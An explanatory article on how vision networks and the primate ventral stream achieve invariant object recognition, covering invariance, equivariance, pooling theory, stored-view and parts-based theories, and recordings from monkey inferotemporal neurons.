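# Invariant object representations in vision networks and how to read them

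## What an invariant representation is

An invariant object representation is a code for an object, in a brain or an artificial network, that stays the same when the object's image changes. People can recognise a cup from different angles, at different distances and in different light, and trained vision networks can do much of this too. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers want to know how brains and networks get from such varied images to the name "cup", and how to find the code responsible among the thousands of numbers a network computes for each image.

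Recognition is harder than it feels. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and the simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one grid from the other and average the differences. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, tested this method on photographs of 25 men without glasses or beards, taken with tight control over head position, light and camera angle. They compared pictures of the same man with pictures of different men. Moving the light from the left of the face to the right changed the raw image more than replacing the man did, for all 25 faces. So did moving the camera 34 degrees to the side. A smile changed the image so little that raw comparison still identified every man. Human subjects, tested on the same database, identified upright faces in new views and new lighting more than 97 percent of the time.

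Filtering the images first helped only partly. Adini and colleagues tried 107 filters and similar operations, including edge maps, which keep only abrupt changes in brightness. The best still missed 20 percent of the faces when the light moved, and every one missed more than half when the camera moved. For smaller changes, such as a camera shift of 17 degrees, the best missed about 8 percent. The test was small, with only 25 faces, but it was also easy, because only one thing changed at a time and every face sat in the same place in the frame.

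### The basic terms

A viewing condition is anything that changes the image of an object without changing the object, such as position, size, viewpoint, lighting or background. Pose is narrower, covering only the object's position, size and orientation relative to the viewer. In the face experiment, altering the light changed a viewing condition but not the pose, while moving the camera changed both.

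The other terms describe responses. Write $x$ for the input, $g$ for a change of viewing condition and $f(x)$ for the response. The response may be the activation of one unit (a unit is a single artificial neuron, and its activation is the number it gives for an image) or the list of such numbers for a whole layer. A response is invariant to $g$ if, for every input,

$$f(gx) = f(x).$$

It is equivariant if it changes in a regular, predictable way:

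$$f(gx) = g\,f(x).$$

On the left side of the equation, $g$ acts on the input, and on the right it acts on the activations. These can be quite different operations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a case in which rotating the image shifts the activations sideways by a distance that depends on the angle. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) writes the right-hand side as $M_g f(x)$ to distinguish the two operations. Invariance is then the special case in which $M_g$ leaves the activations unchanged.

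If a layer loses no information about the image, some $M_g$ always exists, because you can run the layer backwards to recover the image, change the image, and run the layer forwards again. Every such layer would therefore count as equivariant, and the definition would not distinguish between them. To avoid this, Lenc and Vedaldi want $M_g$ to be simple, for instance linear, and the same for all images.

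A response is selective if it differs between objects or properties. Tolerance is invariance that is partial or holds only over a limited range, and researchers use the word mostly for neurons, which are rarely exactly invariant. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes a neuron as tolerant if it keeps its ranking of objects as the viewing condition changes, even if the strength of its response changes. Suppose a neuron fires 50, 30 and 10 times a second for a chair, a cup and a shoe at the centre of gaze, and 25, 15 and 5 times a second when they appear off to one side. The neuron is not invariant to position, because its rates have halved, but it is tolerant because it still responds most to the chair and least to the shoe.

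### Four units and a cup

Four hypothetical units each activate most strongly for a cup seen from a different angle: 0 degrees (the front), 90, 180 and 270. Each unit activates weakly for the two neighbouring views and not at all for the opposite view.

| Cup turned by | 0° unit | 90° unit | 180° unit | 270° unit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 90° | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
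| 180° | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 270° | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A quarter turn of the cup shifts the same four numbers along by one unit, and the last number wraps round to the front. This is equivariance, where $g$ on the left of the formula means "turn the cup" and $g$ on the right means "shift the list". The pose is easy to read off because it is the preferred view of the unit with the highest value. No single unit is invariant, since even the first takes the values 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 as the cup makes a full turn.

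The maximum is 1.0 in every row, so it is invariant to these turns, but the angle cannot be recovered from it alone. Taking a maximum or an average over units in this way is called pooling, and several theories of vision rely on it. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) justifies building an equivariant network first on the grounds that rotation equivariance is easy to turn into rotation invariance. Units arranged like the four in the table do occur in trained networks. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) apply the same formula to ten rotated copies of a curve-detecting unit.

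The example is simplified in two ways. First, invariance at the four tested angles does not guarantee invariance at the angles between them. A cup turned by 45 degrees falls between two units, each of which might give 0.7, and then the maximum drops to 0.7 as well. Second, the example simplifies $g$. Rotating a photograph only moves its pixels, and rotating it back restores the original, but turning a real cup brings into view a handle that the first photograph did not contain. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) note in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* that images of an object rotating in three dimensions do not form a group. Their main theorems assume a group, meaning a set of reversible, combinable operations on images. In the cup example, $x$ therefore has to stand for the cup in its pose, not the flat picture.

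A fifth unit that always gives 1.0 would be perfectly invariant to the turning of the cup, but it would also give 1.0 to a bowl and a blank wall. Anselmi and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that two images have the same representation if and only if one is a transformed version of the other. The constant unit fails the "only if" condition. A unit that stays at zero has the same defect, which is why *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) measures a unit's invariance only on images that activate it.

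Practical scores build this in. An early one, by Goodfellow and colleagues, divides how often a unit fires across transformed versions of its best images by how often it fires for images in general. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) explains the division: a unit that arbitrary inputs set off would otherwise look invariant. If a unit fires for every view of a cup but for only 1 percent of all images, it scores 1/0.01 = 100, and the constant unit scores 1. Selectivity also has scores of its own. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses

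$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu}{|\mu_{\max}| + |\mu| + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that drives it most, $\mu$ is its mean over all classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constant unit gets 0. A unit that gives 1.0 for cups and 0.2 for each of nine other classes has $\mu$ = 0.28 and scores about 0.56. This formula contains nothing about views, so a good value on it has to come together with a good value for invariance.

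One reason to discard an object's pose is that learning then takes fewer examples. Anselmi and colleagues consider an image $p$ pixels wide containing an object $k$ pixels wide, somewhere on a plain background. A linear learner that always receives the object in the centre needs fewer examples by a factor of $(p/k)^2$. For a 20-pixel cup in a 200-pixel image, the factor is 100. This calculation assumes a plain background and that only the object's position changes, so it illustrates the reduction but does not predict its size for photographs.

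### Networks and the ventral stream

A convolutional network slides small filters, each a grid of weights, over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Because each filter is the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the activations, which makes the network equivariant to position except at image borders and in layers that skip positions. *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that convolutional networks are generally not equivariant to other transformations, such as rotation. Any regularity in how they respond to a turned cup or a change in lighting must come from training or from additional design features.

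A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, every patch takes in information from all the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each image. Patches showing distant parts of an object can therefore influence each other from the first layer on. The design does not guarantee invariance to position in general, because shifting the image by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

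A network's training method can be chosen separately from its architecture. Training with labels adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the category name given with each photograph. All views of a cup carry the same label, so this rewards an output that doesn't depend on the view. Self-supervised training uses no labels. One common version makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring, and trains the network to give both similar activations. Another hides patches of the photograph and trains the network to fill them in. Only the first version directly rewards invariance to the chosen alterations. Training on image-text pairs rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption. The best-known model trained this way is OpenAI's CLIP, which has convolutional and transformer versions. *Feature contamination* applies its selectivity score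 to one of each.

The biological counterpart is the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in people and monkeys. Signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last purely visual stage in monkeys. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate a delay of roughly 10 milliseconds per area, so image-specific activity is present through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. V1 neurons respond to simple features such as edges. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, a review, describes IT neurons as selective for identity and largely invariant to location, viewpoint, lighting and contrast. DiCarlo and colleagues prefer the word "tolerant" and stress that most IT neurons respond to many different objects. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of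 Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) reports that after 2012, artificial networks whose design descends from models of the ventral stream came close to human accuracy, and neuroscientists began to show that these networks were also the leading models of the brain's mechanisms.

### Decodable, invariant, used

Someone who reports that a layer "represents" the cup may be making any of three claims.

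The weakest requirement is that identity is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. Even the retina meets this requirement. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, picture a space with one axis for each neuron, in which every image is a point. The points that one face produces across poses, sizes and lighting conditions form a curved surface, the object manifold. In the retina, the manifolds of two faces lie together like two crumpled sheets of paper. They do not cross, except where two objects cast the same image, so the information about identity is already present, but no flat boundary separates them. Researchers therefore usually require identity to be decodable by a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. A single downstream neuron could compute such a sum and apply a threshold to it.

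A successful linear probe does not establish the second claim, that the response stays the same across views. The four cup units add up to 1.4 in every row of the table. If other objects give totals below 1, a probe with equal weights and a threshold of 1 detects the cup from all four sides, even though every unit's response changes with the view. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with two populations of simulated IT neurons. Each neuron in the first was merely tolerant, with a broad preference for certain poses, positions and sizes, while each neuron in the second was perfectly invariant. A linear boundary separated the two faces in both populations. The first population also preserved information about pose, but the second lost it because each manifold had shrunk to a single point.

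In *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015) add the two remaining possibilities, tangled manifolds that keep the pose and tangled manifolds that have lost it. They call both separable arrangements view-invariant, although the responses stay the same only in the collapsed one. A robot that has to pick up the cup by its handle needs the separable arrangement that keeps the pose. The researchers also excluded 17 of the 51 object categories in their turntable photographs, because objects such as a plain ball or an apple look alike from all sides, and steady activations for them are not evidence that the network is invariant.

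The third claim is that the network uses the information. Suppose the output "cup" depends only on the first of the four units. A probe on the layer would detect the cup from every side, and a unit computing the maximum would be perfectly invariant, yet the network would recognise the cup only from the front. Recording more activations in that layer would not reveal this, because they are the same whichever units the output depends on. An experimenter has to silence units or change their activations and see whether the output changes. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* reports a check of this kind, in which switching off every unit that a given image did not activate left the network as robust to transformations as before.

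In brains, researchers can use damage and artificial stimulation to test whether an animal relies on a representation. DiCarlo and colleagues cite experiments in which activating IT neurons biased what monkeys reported seeing, and others in which damage to IT impaired the ability to tell complex objects apart. The damage did not always have a severe effect, and sometimes it had none. Only some of the lesion experiments tested recognition across changed viewing conditions. The rest show at most that the animals needed IT to recognise objects, not that they relied on its tolerance to such changes.

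## Theories of how vision could achieve invariance

The retina's output contains enough information to tell two faces apart, but no simple readout can use it, so a theory of recognition has to explain how later areas change its form. In what is now called the untangling hypothesis, DiCarlo and Cox proposed that each area of the ventral stream transforms the output of the area before it, flattening the tangled object manifolds a little and moving them apart, so that by IT a flat boundary can separate one object from the others.

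Each visual area can do part of this. A V1 neuron receives signals from a small patch of the image, so it cannot respond to a whole cup, but V1 can flatten the manifolds of the small patterns that fall within such patches. V2 can then do the same with V1's output, and so on up to IT.

A toy example shows how an extra unit can untangle two objects. Suppose a unit gives 1 for a cup seen from the left, 3 for the same cup seen from the right, and 2 for a bowl. No threshold on this unit separates the cup from the bowl, because the bowl's value lies between the cup's two values. A second unit that computes the square of the first unit's distance from 2 gives 1 for both views of the cup and 0 for the bowl, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. DiCarlo and Cox note that V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, enough for many added units like this one. They also suggest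 that the visual system devotes more neurons to common patterns and learns which images belong together from the order in which they arrive.

DiCarlo and Cox passed images of two computer-modelled faces, varying in pose, size, position and lighting, through 500 simulated V1 neurons, and the manifolds stayed tangled. Simulated IT neurons could separate the same faces, but only because DiCarlo and Cox had set the neurons' tuning to identity and pose by hand. They did not know how to compute such responses from real images, so the simulation shows what kind of tuning would be enough but not how a brain could arrive at it. Recordings gave firmer support. A linear classifier could read an object's category from about 200 real IT neurons despite changes in position and size, but it failed on an equally large simulated V1 population. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the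 Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, quantify untangling with a measure called manifold capacity.

A flat boundary accepts every pattern on its "cup" side, however little the pattern resembles a cup. This would make the boundary too generous if all those patterns occurred, but DiCarlo and Cox argue that most never do. Neurons have minimum and maximum firing rates, and their tuning overlaps, so a population can produce only a small fraction of the conceivable combinations of firing rates.

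### Parts or stored views

The untangling hypothesis describes what the final code should make easy, but not what the code consists of. Psychologists had already been debating its contents for two decades. *Visual Object Recognition* (Peissig and Tarr, 2007) reviews the debate, in which Tarr was a leading advocate of stored views.

One group of theories relied on structural descriptions. In 1978 David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed that people represent an object as a set of simple volumes, positioned relative to the object and not the viewer, so the description of a cup would be the same wherever the viewer stood. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) developed this idea into the best-known theory of this kind. It proposes that the visual system splits an image where its outline bends sharply inward, then matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes called geons, such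 as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. A cup, for example, is represented as a cylinder with a curved tube beside it.

Biederman distinguished the geons by five properties of edges that are easy to detect in a flat image, including curvature, collinearity and symmetry. These properties persist through most changes of viewpoint. A straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, and a brick shows three arrowhead-shaped corners, three L-shaped corners and one Y-shaped corner across a wide range of viewpoints. The theory describes relations between parts only roughly, as "above" or "beside".

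Biederman's theory therefore predicts that people should recognise a familiar object as quickly and accurately in an unfamiliar view as in a familiar one, provided that they can recover the same geons. Performance should drop if a cup hides its handle, because the description changes, or if the picture is upside down, because "above" becomes "below". Biederman confined the theory to everyday categories, so it explains how someone tells a cup from a bowl but not how they tell their own cup from a colleague's. The approach depends on the assumption, stated in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational models of vision object recognition*, that the relations between parts are detectable in every view from which a person would recognise the object.

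Other theories held that memory stores views of an object much as the person saw it. These theories predict that people recognize an object more slowly and less accurately the further it is from the stored views. Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker tested this in 1989 with shapes that nobody had seen before. Familiar objects would have been a poor test, since people have seen a cup from so many sides that they might name it quickly from any of them even if they relied entirely on stored views. Tarr and Pinker taught people to name the shapes at a few orientations and then showed them the shapes at others. People became slower and made more errors the further a shape was from a trained orientation.

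At first Tarr and Pinker explained this by mental rotation, in which the viewer turns an image in the mind until it lines up with a stored one. Peissig and Tarr give up that explanation, because a brain-imaging study of 2002 found that mental rotation and object recognition engaged different regions. The alternative came from Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman in 1990. In their model nothing rotates. The model compares the new view $v$ with every stored view $v_i$ and adds up the similarities. A simplified version is

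$$s(v) = \sum_i e^{-d(v,\,v_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference between two views and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off.

Suppose that memory holds views of a cup at 0 and 60 degrees, that $d$ is the angle between views, and that $\sigma$ is 30 degrees. A new view at 30 degrees scores about 1.21, with 0.61 from each stored view. A new view at −30 degrees is just as far from the nearest stored view but scores only 0.61 + 0.01 = 0.62. Recognition should therefore be easier for views between the stored ones than for views outside their range, a prediction that theories based on structural descriptions do not make.

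Heinrich Bülthoff and Edelman tested the model in 1992. People did best on views between the trained ones, worse on views beyond them along the same axis, and worst when the object turned about the perpendicular axis. Angles alone would not explain the last result, since a 30-degree turn about that axis scores about 0.7 in the example. A model that compares images can explain it only if some turns change the image more than others of the same size.

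These results are strong evidence against the claim that recognition never depends on viewpoint, but weaker evidence against Biederman's theory, which does not cover distinguishing between objects built from the same parts.

### Simple cells, complex cells and HMAX

A third line of theory, unlike either side of the dispute, began from neurons. It goes back to two kinds of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in V1. A simple cell responds to an edge of one orientation at one position. A complex cell also responds to an edge of one orientation, but it keeps responding when the edge shifts slightly. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position.

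HMAX, a model that Maximilian Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999, repeats this arrangement in several layers. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, give its basic step as

$$C(I) = \max_i \,\langle I, g_i t\rangle .$$

Here $I$ is the image, $t$ is a stored template (a small pattern), and $g_i t$ is that template moved to position $i$. The brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies the two patterns pixel by pixel and adds the results. If the two patterns have the same overall strength, the dot product is largest when they match. Each "simple" unit computes one dot product, and the "complex" unit outputs the largest of these.

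Each simple unit responds only to a particular combination of inputs, which makes the model more selective. Any one of several simple units can activate a complex unit, so the model also becomes more tolerant. In the first layer, a complex unit covers a small range of positions and sizes, and in the last it usually covers everything visible in one glance. Convolutional networks fit the same formula, except that they learn their templates through training.

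HMAX mostly builds in its tolerance to position and size by placing a copy of each template everywhere. Robinson and Rolls (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition*, object that this is not biologically plausible, because a synapse can change according to the activity of the neurons it connects but cannot copy the strength of a synapse elsewhere in the cortex. Their own model, VisNet, has to learn its tolerance from sequences of images. Their objection is to how HMAX gets the copies, and the same mathematics applies to any system that has them.

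### Why pooling gives invariance

Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, generalised HMAX from shifts to other transformations. Let $G$ be a finite group of transformations of an image, such as the four quarter turns of a square photograph. As a group, $G$ contains every combination of its members and the inverse of each. Assume also that the transformations are linear and norm-preserving, which means that they leave the sum of the squared pixel values unchanged. A unit that pools over all transformed copies of the template computes

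$$\mu(I) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \eta\big(\langle I, g t\rangle\big),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations and $\eta$ is some fixed function, for instance squaring.

Now transform the image by some $h$ in $G$. Each term becomes $\eta(\langle hI, gt\rangle)$. A linear, norm-preserving transformation does not change a dot product if one applies it to both patterns. Applying the inverse $h^{-1}$ to both sides therefore gives

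$$\langle hI, g t\rangle = \langle I, h^{-1} g t\rangle .$$

Transforming the image has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to the template. As $g$ runs through the whole group, $h^{-1}g$ equals each member exactly once. The sum for $hI$ therefore contains the same terms as the sum for $I$, in a different order, so $\mu(hI) = \mu(I)$.

A strip of four pixels can illustrate this. Let the transformations be shifts to the right, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, and let the template be (1, 2, 0, 0).

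| Image | Dot products with the four shifted templates | Sum | Maximum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 5, 1, 0, 6 | 12 | 6 | 62 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0), the first image shifted | 6, 5, 1, 0 | 12 | 6 | 62 |
| (3, 0, 1, 0), a different image | 3, 2, 1, 6 | 12 | 6 | 50 |

Shifting the image only moves the four dot products along by one place, so every way of pooling them is invariant. Some ways are not selective, though. The sum and the maximum are the same for the first and third images, which are not shifted copies of each other, and only the squares distinguish them. Anselmi and colleagues treat the usual kinds of pooling as choices of $\eta$. Leaving the dot products as they are gives the average, squaring them gives a standard model of complex cells, and raising them to a very high power comes close to taking the maximum. Each keeps part of the information in the full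 list of values. Using many templates recovers more of it, and the number required grows slowly with the number of images. By their formula, estimating the differences between a million images takes one and a half times as many templates as for a thousand, at the same precision and with a failure parameter $\delta$ of 0.001.

The derivation does not require the template to resemble the image, so a system that has stored how a few arbitrary patterns look after every shift can recognise a new object at a new position after seeing it once. Leibo and colleagues tested this in simulations by shifting 256-pixel-wide pictures of faces and random noise up to 40 pixels to either side. The system recognised faces equally well across the whole range of shifts when its templates were made from noise, and the same was true for recognising noise with templates made from faces.

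### Where the derivation breaks down

Real images do not wrap round, so an object that moves far enough leaves the limited window over which a unit pools. Anselmi and colleagues calculate that if the window extends $b$ pixels to either side of its centre, the object $b'$ and the template $a$, the response stays constant for shifts up to $b - b' - a$. With $b = 50$, $b' = 20$ and $a = 5$, that is 25 pixels. Smaller templates allow larger shifts, but tolerance to changes in size favours templates with a narrow range of spatial frequencies, which have to be wide. Anselmi and colleagues argue that the best compromise is a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades towards its edges. V1 neurons have roughly this kind of tuning.

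Rotation in depth causes a deeper problem. Suppose two white cups are identical except that one has a logo on the back. They look the same in photographs taken from the front, but different once both are turned by 180 degrees. This rotation is therefore not an operation on photographs, because a single input would need two different outputs. Rotations form a group when they act on solid objects, but the eye receives only flat projections of those objects. The derivation needs an $h$ that acts on the image and an $h^{-1}$ that undoes it, and neither exists here. Changes in lighting have a similar problem, since their effect depends on what the object is made of. According to *Neurally plausible mechanisms for learning selective and invariant representations*, transformations that do not form a group are by far the majority among real objects.

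Approximate invariance is still possible if the templates come from objects that turn in nearly the same way. Most faces have a nose in the middle and eyes set back on either side, so a left turn changes the images of different faces in similar ways. Anselmi and colleagues propose storing a few key views of a template face, for example at 30, 90 and 120 degrees to each side, each with a small range of rotations. A complex unit pools over one of these ranges and is roughly invariant only within that range. Covering all views therefore requires several units, each with a preferred view. IT does contain neurons tuned to particular views.

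Leibo and colleagues tested this version too. They used 40 faces and two families of 20 artificial objects, one based on a cone and the other on a pyramid between two walls. Pooling over stored views beat a direct comparison of pixels only when the templates and the test objects came from the same family. They also measured how similarly the members of a class change in appearance as they rotate, by comparing the frame-to-frame changes in videos. Faces scored highest among the natural categories. Artificial wire objects, similar to those in many classic experiments on stored views, scored lowest of all.

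That result matters to the older dispute because, if Leibo and colleagues are right, experiments with wire shapes exaggerate how much recognition usually depends on having seen the particular object from a nearby angle. Someone learning a new wire object has only the views they have seen of it, because the wire objects they already know don't help, whereas someone meeting a new face can draw on thousands of other faces.

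### Keeping the pose

Even where complete invariance is achievable, it has a price. If $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every pose, then any readout $r$ of the activations satisfies

$$r(f(gx)) = r(f(x)).$$

If a representation is exactly invariant to pose, every readout, however complicated, gives the same answer whether a cup's handle is on the left or the right, because the activations it receives are identical. If the invariance is only approximate, the small remaining differences may still reveal the pose, unless noise obscures them.

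The alternative is to keep identity and pose along different directions of the same code, as in the toy example of the cup and the bowl. The second unit separated the objects, while the first still gave 1 for the left view of the cup and 3 for the right. A readout could use either direction without disturbing the other. DiCarlo and Cox draw a larger case with five objects, each varying in two ways, in a space of seven dimensions. Such a code could give each object its own axis and use the remaining two for the two pose angles. Viewed from one direction, each object separates from the other four, and viewed from another, all five line up by pose. Three dimensions would be too few for this, but a brain area or a network layer has thousands.

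The two groups of theorists disagree about what the ventral stream is for. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that its main goal is to produce a representation that does not change with viewing conditions. DiCarlo and Cox deny that the goal is invariance in single neurons, and they consider the limited tolerance of real IT neurons an advantage because it preserves information about position, size and pose. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because, in the hierarchy that Anselmi and colleagues describe, the lower layers pool over smaller ranges and remain available to memory. A system could therefore take identity from the top layer and position from lower ones.

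### What theory can settle without measurement

Some of these conclusions need no experiment. No readout can recover pose from an exactly invariant code, and no visual system can work out the unseen back of a single cup without knowledge of other objects. The pooling proof is just as secure, but it shows only that a system with the right templates would be invariant, not that any brain or trained network works this way.

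Agreement with known anatomy is limited evidence for a theory, because different theories can fit the same anatomy. Pooling over rotations requires rotated copies of each template, and *Relationships between the degrees of freedom in the affine Gaussian derivative model* interprets the orderly map of edge orientations in a cat's visual cortex as such a set. But a visual system that detected geons would also need detectors for edges at every orientation. Anselmi and colleagues make a bolder prediction, that every visual and auditory area should contain simple and complex cells, but they define the two types more broadly than physiologists do, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

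Theory also cannot predict which code training will produce. Bakry and colleagues note that it is not obvious whether training a network to name categories will collapse its object manifolds or preserve them. Both outcomes fit the labels equally well, so the only way to find out is to examine the trained network.

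## Recordings from neurons in monkeys and people

If recognition relies on stored views, IT should contain many neurons that respond to an object seen from one side, and perhaps a few that combine their signals and respond to it from every side. Physiologists can look for both kinds by using a fine electrode to count the spikes (electrical impulses) of single neurons in a monkey's IT while it looks at pictures. The review *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* reports that IT neurons tolerate changes in position, size, contrast, lighting and spatial frequency, but that only some tolerate changes in viewpoint.

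### Measuring a neuron's tolerance

To measure tolerance, an experimenter shows several objects under at least two viewing conditions and checks whether the neuron's responses rank them in the same order. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, did this with 45 animals and man-made things, each shown once in profile and once turned by about 45 degrees. The monkeys had never seen the pictures before. For each of 111 neurons, they calculated the correlation between its firing rates for the 45 profile views and for the 45 turned views. A neuron whose rates all halved in the turned view would still get a correlation of 1, because an overall change in strength doesn't affect correlation.

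The correlation averaged 0.42 and was statistically significant for 84 of the 111 neurons. Some of the gap between 0.42 and 1 must be due to noise, because the monkeys saw each picture only eight times and a neuron's firing rate varies between showings of the same picture.

A high correlation can also come from the pictures, because some objects, such as a wine glass, look the same from every side. Ratan Murty and Arun therefore compared the neurons with the raw images, using the index

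$$\frac{O - V}{O + V},$$

where $O$ is the change caused by swapping one object for another and $V$ is the change caused by turning an object. A value of 1 means that only identity matters, and −1 means that only the view does. Over all 990 pairs of objects, the index averaged 0.09 for pixels and 0.34 for IT neurons. IT therefore adds a good deal of invariance to what the images already contain, though it remains well short of 1.

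A second test uses the whole population. The experimenter fits a linear classifier to the responses to one view of each object and tests it on the other view. This test is stricter than fitting a classifier to all the views at once, because that classifier could succeed by learning each view separately.

### Neurons tuned to single views

In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1995) recorded from 970 IT neurons in two monkeys. They had trained the monkeys to recognise computer-generated objects unlike anything in their surroundings, some shaped like bent wire and others like lumpy amoebas. For the objects used in the main recordings, the monkeys identified the target in at least 95 percent of views, taken from every side, and rarely mistook another object for it.

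Of the 796 neurons that responded to any picture, only three matched that performance by responding to a particular object from every side. Another 61 responded most to one or two views of a target, and more to those views than to any of the 60 to 120 other objects in the test. As the object turned away from such a view, their firing fell along a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 29 degrees, the same shape used in Poggio and Edelman's model of stored views. On such a curve, a turn of 58 degrees reduces the response above the background rate to 14 percent of its peak.

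At least one of the neurons seems to have been detecting more than a simple feature that happened to be visible from one side. Its preferred views of a wire object all contained an upside-down V, but it hardly responded to several other wire objects that contained the same shape.

For some objects the monkeys had trained on heavily, Logothetis and colleagues found several neurons tuned to different views of the same object. Together these neurons could cover a full rotation, as the four cup units do, which would explain how the monkeys recognised objects from any angle with almost no invariant neurons. But the recordings did not show whether any later neuron combined their signals.

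The comparison of object classes by Leibo and colleagues suggests that wire objects are also an unfavourable case for finding tolerance. Ratan Murty and Arun think this is the most likely reason they found so much more tolerance in untrained monkeys.

Training seems to help with objects that resemble each other. In *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex*, Okamura, Fukano and colleagues (2025) cite their group's earlier finding that single neurons in TE, the anterior part of IT, tolerated rotations of 30 to 60 degrees after monkeys had learned to tell such objects apart at several angles. Single neurons in TEO, the posterior part, did not.

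A population might still carry information that no single neuron does. To check, Okamura and colleagues took 109 neurons from TE and 105 from TEO, fitted classifiers to tell one object from three similar ones at a single angle, and tested them at other angles. For objects whose views the monkeys had learned to link, the classifiers using TE neurons performed above chance at rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, while those using TEO neurons did so only at 30 degrees.

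The tolerance was slight. Okamura and colleagues measured performance by $d'$, which is 0 at chance. At the angle used for fitting, $d'$ for TE neurons reached 2.53, enough to detect 90 percent of the targets while mistaking about 11 percent of the other objects for targets. After a 30-degree turn, $d'$ levelled off at about 0.28 as they added neurons. At that level, a classifier that detects half of the targets also mistakes 39 percent of the other objects for targets. The 90-degree result appeared only when they pooled the two monkeys' data.

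### Invariance takes time

Averaging over a whole response hides how it changes over time. Ratan Murty and Arun cut each response into slices of 20 milliseconds and fitted separate classifiers to each slice. They also grouped the objects by how much narrower each one looked after turning. A motorbike in profile narrows a lot, whereas a pepper hardly changes.

For the 22 objects that narrowed most, classifiers read the view best at 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared, identity within a single view at 100 milliseconds, and identity across views at 140 milliseconds. For the other 23 objects, view information was weak, and identity information across views peaked at about 120 milliseconds. In a smaller experiment with 23 neurons and six views of each object, view information again came first, but both kinds of identity information peaked at 100 milliseconds.

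Ratan Murty and Arun repeatedly drew random samples from the 111 neurons to test how much the order depended on which neurons were included. Identity across views peaked later than the view in 97 percent of the samples, but each intermediate step held in only 83 percent. They also report very small p-values for all these comparisons, but these treat the random samples as independent measurements, so drawing more samples would lower the p-values without adding any data. The percentages are a better guide, and they support the overall order more strongly than the intermediate steps.

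The early signal may reflect an object's scale or proportions, as Ratan Murty and Arun suggest, rather than viewpoint itself. Profile pictures were wider than the others, so a classifier could tell the two views apart by width alone. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel also predicted fairly well how strongly the early responses grouped them by view, with a correlation of 0.6.

The later invariance may also be simpler than it sounds. When the objects were reduced to white silhouettes, classifiers still generalised across views for the objects that narrowed most as they turned, but did much worse for the rounder ones. The outline of a motorbike keeps its distinctive bumps as it turns, so a neuron could respond to it across views without any information about its three-dimensional shape. Stretching a picture of the turned object to the width of its profile can partly undo a 45-degree turn,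 though it cannot reveal the object's back. A model that did only this stretching predicted the late grouping by identity about as well as HMAX did, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.35.

### Size and position before rotation

A neuron may seem more tolerant to position than to viewpoint merely because the experimenter moved the object a little and turned it a lot. To make the changes comparable, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, turned 10 objects by 30 and 75 degrees in depth and added up how much the pixels changed. They then shrank, shifted or tilted the original picture until its pixels had changed by the same amount. On average, the 75-degree turn changed the pixels as much as shrinking the picture to 71 percent of its original size, shifting it by 2.7 degrees of visual angle, or tilting it by about 40 degrees.

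The 127 neurons kept their preferences about equally well after the smaller changes in size, position, tilt and viewpoint. After the larger changes, about 42 percent of neurons still had a significant correlation for size and position, but only 28 percent did for tilt and viewpoint. Neurons that tolerated one kind of change also tended to tolerate the others, so the four tolerances do not seem to belong to separate groups of neurons.

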